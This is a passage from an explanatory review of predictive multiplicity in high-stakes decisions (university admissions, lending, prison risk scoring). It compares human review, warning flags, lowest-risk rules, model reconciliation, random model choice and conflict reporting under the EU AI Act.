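Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested how far this happens at a selective American university. Standardised tests had become optional and applications had risen, so the university gave its admissions officers a score to help them decide where to spend their time. The researchers built two models to predict the officers' decisions. Both used the same features and training procedure, but the first learned from one past year of applications and the second from two. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from past data, the first model ranked the admitted one higher 87% of the time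 and the second did so 88% of the time.

Officers saw each score as a decile from 1 to 10. The two models gave different deciles to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%), and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 deciles. For each applicant, officers saw the decile from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it was. This let the researchers measure the effect of a more favourable score without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

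When the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher decile and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. The researchers also found no clear effect among applicants whom at least one model put in the top two deciles. But the interval includes an effect of one point, which would matter to applicants because it would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter.

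The researchers then checked whether the effect was larger when the models disagreed more. Their table has the wrong sign in the rows where the first model gave the higher score. For example, when that model's decile was three higher, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants if they saw the higher decile and 1.6% if they saw the lower one, but the table lists the effect as negative. With the signs corrected, applicants whose deciles differed by two or three were admitted more often when officers saw the higher one, by about 1.7 percentage points on average, while those whose deciles differed by five were admitted less often. A real effect should grow with the gap, so this pattern may well be chance. Still, the corrected results support the conclusion of no effect slightly less than the published table does.

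It's also unclear why the effect was so small. Officers may have given the scores little weight, or used them but ignored modest differences. Admission rates did rise with the displayed decile, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models had learned to predict the officers' decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if every officer had ignored the scores.

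The experiment suggests that withholding disputed scores would have done little to make the officers' decisions more consistent, because those decisions reflected little of the models' disagreement. This evidence about abstention is indirect, since officers saw a score for every applicant and the results don't show how they decide without one. The results also don't show whether officers decided well, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

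Other reviewers may behave differently. The admissions officers were experienced, had essays and recommendation letters to read, and never used the score as a cut-off. A loan officer who sees only the credit file the models used has much less to add. Reviewers can also be arbitrary, and the experiment did not test whether two officers would have reached the same decision about the same applicant.

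Field studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues show that people can either reduce or increase racial disparities when they review an algorithm's recommendations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between Black and white children was 9% when staff screened child welfare calls, compared with 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override recommended bail conditions with harsher ones for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. An institution therefore needs to measure its reviewers' errors for each group before relying on those reviewers to correct the ensemble's errors.

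### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

An institution that sends uncertain cases to its staff must decide whether to show them the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues compare *selective abstention*, which hides an uncertain prediction from the official, with *selective friction*, which displays it with a yellow warning flag. In both designs the official makes every decision, and the uncertainty threshold determines only what the official sees.

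Their threshold uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when a model is certain and 1 when it gives both outcomes a probability of one half:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

At a threshold of 0.9, the system would hide or flag any prediction with a probability between about 0.32 and 0.68. This threshold applies to one model's uncertainty, but a developer could use self-consistency in the same way.

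Withholding the prediction makes sense if officials decide uncertain cases better without it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this is usually true in lending or criminal justice, where the official knows no more than the model about whether someone will default or reoffend. Withholding also discards information the official would probably want, such as the fact that 80 of 100 models predict an applicant will repay.

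The argument is weaker when the models are almost evenly split. A vote of 51 to 50 contains very little information, yet a screen that reads "will default", even with a yellow flag, may push the official towards refusal. A better warning would show the vote itself, so the official could see that almost half the models predicted the opposite.

Sargeant and colleagues also see a legal reason to prefer warnings. Under the Equality Act, a bank whose threshold disadvantages a protected group must show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. They conclude that warnings are more likely to pass this test because the official keeps access to the prediction. A bank that withheld predictions might have to explain why a warning would not have been enough.

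Warnings can also lead to discrimination. If the system flags one group more often, officials may review its members more slowly or with more suspicion. Some of those flags may not reflect real uncertainty, because a model can be well calibrated for the whole population but poorly calibrated for a minority. In that case, the bank should correct the model rather than warn staff about it.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer warnings on legal grounds only. They leave open whether warnings improve decisions, and the research they review gives reason to doubt it. People often follow wrong recommendations, have trouble interpreting uncertainty, and accept a model's advice more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the advice is right. An institution could adapt the admissions experiment to test which design suits its staff. It would randomly withhold some uncertain predictions and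 flag others, then compare the decisions with later outcomes.

### Giving each person the lowest risk

A second rule can settle disputed cases without a reviewer. Singh and Castillo, in their study of the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi, propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. If the outcome is yes or no, the rule predicts that a person will reoffend only when all 78 models predict it. This changes nothing for the nearly 70% of people on whom the models were unanimous, and everyone else counts as low risk.

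The study used 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. Each record had 20 fixed features, such as age at first offense, and 23 that could change, such as education. Reoffending meant returning to prison within five years for a crime committed after release. This is hard to determine because some people return to prison for crimes that predate their first sentence. The researchers wrote a program to apply the legal rules and refined it with specialists from the Catalan justice department until its labels matched theirs. They tested the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

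The table compares four methods on this group. The researchers started their search for the 78 models from SLIM, a type of simple points system. CatBoost is a more complex model that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders classified correctly and the share of non-reoffenders classified correctly. The gaps are the largest differences, in percentage points, between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

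| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| SLIM | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest-risk rule | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 | 5.9 |

The accuracy figures can mislead because 71% of the group did not reoffend. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would be 71% accurate, about the same as RisCanvi and the lowest-risk rule. RisCanvi predicts "no" for nearly everyone and misses 84% of reoffenders. The lowest-risk rule has about the same balanced accuracy as CatBoost and SLIM.

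The lowest-risk rule protects the public less well than SLIM does. Out of 1,000 people released, about 290 reoffend. SLIM misses 49 of them and wrongly flags 305 of the other 710, while the lowest-risk rule misses 90 and wrongly flags 197. The rule therefore wrongly flags 108 fewer people but misses 41 more reoffenders, so it is better than SLIM only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Compared with RisCanvi, the rule misses 154 fewer reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 more people.

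Singh and Castillo also tried a majority vote, a random choice of model and a highest-risk rule, and the lowest-risk rule had the best balanced accuracy. Part of its advantage may be unrelated to disagreement between the models. SLIM's false positive rate rose from 26% on the training records to 43% on the 2019 releases, so the models were predicting reoffending too often, and any rule that lowered scores would have helped. One likely cause is that the training records for 2015 to 2018 included only reoffenders, because five years had not yet passed for everyone else. A single model with a higher cut-off might have done as well, but Singh and Castillo did not make that comparison.

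The false positive gap of half a point will also probably widen. On the training records, the same rule had a gap of 14.2 points. Women made up less than 4% of all releases, so the 2019 group probably included only about 70 women, and reclassifying one or two of them could move the gap by several points.

Singh and Castillo also defend the lowest-risk rule by appealing to *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should benefit the accused. Spanish law calls the final report on a prisoner a "probability judgment", which they read as an admission that doubt remains. A prisoner can't normally see the scoring rule, let alone show that an equally good model would have rated him lower. The lowest-risk rule in effect gives him that lower rating automatically. Unlike a majority vote, it also takes each score from one simple points system that staff can inspect.

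A serious objection is that the rule depends on the most lenient model in the pool. Suppose 98% of the models that the search could produce would flag a prisoner. If the models were independent draws, a pool of ten would flag him unanimously 82% of the time, but a pool of 78 would do so only 21% of the time. A larger pool therefore makes the rule more lenient even when the evidence about the prisoner is the same. The institution would need to fix the size of the pool and the tolerance in advance, or require more than one dissenting model.

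The principle also applies only where a prediction can lead to punishment, as Singh and Castillo acknowledge. A bank could lend to anyone at least one model accepts, but some borrowers would then take on debts they couldn't repay. In medicine, neither prediction is lenient, because wrongly calling a patient healthy can do as much harm as wrongly calling them sick.

A rule about scores doesn't determine how people use them. RisCanvi's rating is advisory, and prison staff can change it. Singh and Castillo cite reports that prosecutors used a high computer score to oppose parole even after staff had lowered it. An institution that wants disputed predictions to have no effect has to control who can see and quote them.

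### Editing the models until they agree

*Reconciliation* tries to remove the disagreement itself. Its starting point is that if two models give clearly different probabilities for the same set of people, at least one of them must be wrong about that set, and past outcomes can help show which. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turn this idea into a procedure:

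1. Find the two models whose probabilities differ most on *validation* records, which have known outcomes and played no part in training.
2. Collect the people for whom one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's.
3. Find which model has the larger error on those people, and shift its probabilities.
4. Keep the shift only if it reduces that model's error, then apply it to new people about whom the two models disagree in the same way.
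5. Repeat until the models nearly agree or no further shift helps.

The size of the shift is

λ·(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)·(p̄ − f̄)

where ȳ is the share of these people with a positive outcome, f̄ is the average probability from the model under correction, and p̄ is the original average across the pool. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight outcomes get relative to agreement. Suppose the worse model gives 200 past borrowers an average probability of repaying of 0.70, the pool's average is 0.56, and half of them repaid. With λ at one half, the shift is 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.5 × (−0.14) = −0.17, and the model's average falls to 0.53.

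The researchers tested the method on income, COMPAS and two sets of census records. For each dataset, they kept the 25 best models from a mix of types. The table shows relative changes in accuracy compared with averaging the models' probabilities. Here, two models disagree about a person when their probabilities for that person differ by more than 0.05.

| Dataset | Random choice of model | Best single model | Reconciliation | Fall in disagreement after reconciliation |
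|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.95% | +0.37% | +0.28% | 99.7% |
| COMPAS | −3.29% | +0.43% | −0.73% | 99.8% |
| Moving house | −1.17% | −0.06% | +0.99% | 90.5% |
| Travel time | −4.16% | +2.61% | +2.58% | 96.1% |

Reconciliation nearly eliminated disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. Its advantage over simpler methods is less clear, since the best single model did about as well on income and travel time, and better on COMPAS.

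The fall in disagreement also doesn't show whether an applicant would get the same answer if the bank trained a new pool of models and reconciled it again, which is the important question for her. A developer could make 25 models agree perfectly by replacing each one with their average, but the average of a new pool might still give her a different answer. Haghighat and colleagues measured agreement within each edited pool, not between pools built and edited separately.

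In some disagreements, neither model is right. If a borrower's chance of repaying is close to one half, editing two models that estimate 0.3 and 0.7 may move both to about 0.5. The models then agree, but whether they settle at 0.49 or 0.51 can still depend on chance differences in training. The kappa rule would no longer detect this problem, because all 25 edited models might vote the same way. A developer using both methods should calculate self-consistency before editing the models.

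Reconciliation only examines cases where the models disagree, so it misses errors they all share. Haghighat and colleagues therefore add *local patching*, which compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar past cases. On its own, local patching lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by between 0.5% and 4.2%. The researchers suspect that five similar cases were too few. The formula can also overcorrect. If a model gave five similar past applicants a 0.5 probability of repaying and four of them repaid, the formula can raise the new applicant's probability to 1.

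A third method, *outlier correction*, carries a greater risk. It looks for past cases whose recorded outcomes contradict the models' confident average prediction. It then reverses those outcomes in the training data, or replaces them with the average prediction in the validation data. This helps if the record is wrong. But if the models all misjudge a certain kind of person, the method treats the evidence of their mistake as bad data. An institution should check the original files before it changes any outcome.

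### Choosing a model at random

The simplest way to leave nobody undecided is to draw one model at random from the pool for each person and use its prediction. Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss randomisation as a response to multiplicity, and distinguish a deliberate lottery from a choice that nobody considered. The bank can at least explain that it had several equally good models, that they disagreed, and that it gave each one the same chance.

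Choosing a model at random also gives the minority of models some influence. Suppose 40% of the models would accept an applicant. If three lenders each take a majority vote from the same large pool, all three refuse her. If each lender independently picks one model at random, the chance that at least one accepts her is 78% (1 − 0.6³). This difference matters most when many lenders rely on similar software.

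The main drawback of random choice is lower accuracy. Over many draws, it is only as accurate as the average model in the pool, so it loses any accuracy that a vote or an average gains by cancelling out individual errors. In the experiments by Haghighat and colleagues, that loss was between about 1% and 4%. An institution could limit it by drawing at random only for people on whom the models are almost evenly split, since the majority is a poor guide in those cases.

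Random choice also makes inconsistency explicit. For an applicant with a self-consistency of 0.68, a second draw would change the answer almost a third of the time, so she would have good reason to reapply after a refusal. The bank would therefore have to record the first draw and keep to it for a set period.

Singh and Castillo object that people often react badly to randomisation. That reaction is easy to understand in a prison, where a lottery could give two men with identical records different risk ratings, while the lowest-risk rule would treat them alike. A lottery is easier to defend for loans or university places, especially when there are too few for everyone who qualifies.

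### Reporting conflicts under the EU AI Act

An institution has to know which cases are disputed before it can decide how to handle them. A bank that buys a finished model from a software company may never see the other models the company could have sold it. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to disclose this information. The Act separates *providers*, who develop a system, from *deployers*, who use it, and places most of the duties for high-risk systems on providers.

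The argument combines three articles. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Commission has told the bodies writing technical standards that accuracy means how well a system performs its task, and that the share of correct predictions is only one possible measure. Article 11, through an annex, requires technical documentation to cover accuracy for specific persons, and Article 13 requires instructions to describe performance for them "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues count heavy disagreement between models about a person as poor performance for that person, so they think the documentation should cover it.

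They propose that providers give deployers a tool to calculate the conflict ratio for every person the system assesses. The ratio is the minority's share of the models' votes. If 14 of 101 models disagreed with the majority about one candidate and 48 did about another, an employer could see ratios of 0.14 and 0.48. The provider can't supply these figures in advance because it doesn't know who will apply. For a whole dataset, the provider could report the share of people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.4.

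The legal reading is plausible but not compelling. The full phrase in both provisions is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that separate accuracy figures for women, older applicants and other groups are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues say their proposal goes beyond deployers' current obligations. A conflict ratio is also an incomplete measure of accuracy, because it is zero when every model makes the same mistake. A provider that reported it would still need to report error rates among people on whom the models agree.

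None of these three articles yet binds providers of high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which took effect that July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, recruitment and access to education among the high-risk uses, and Singh and Castillo note that the Act also covers recidivism assessment.

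The technical standards that could settle what accuracy means for one person are also late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A lender or prison in the EU can therefore measure individual conflicts now, but the AI Act does not yet require it. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects. That right can apply whether or not the models agree, so a unanimous vote does not always let an institution skip human review.
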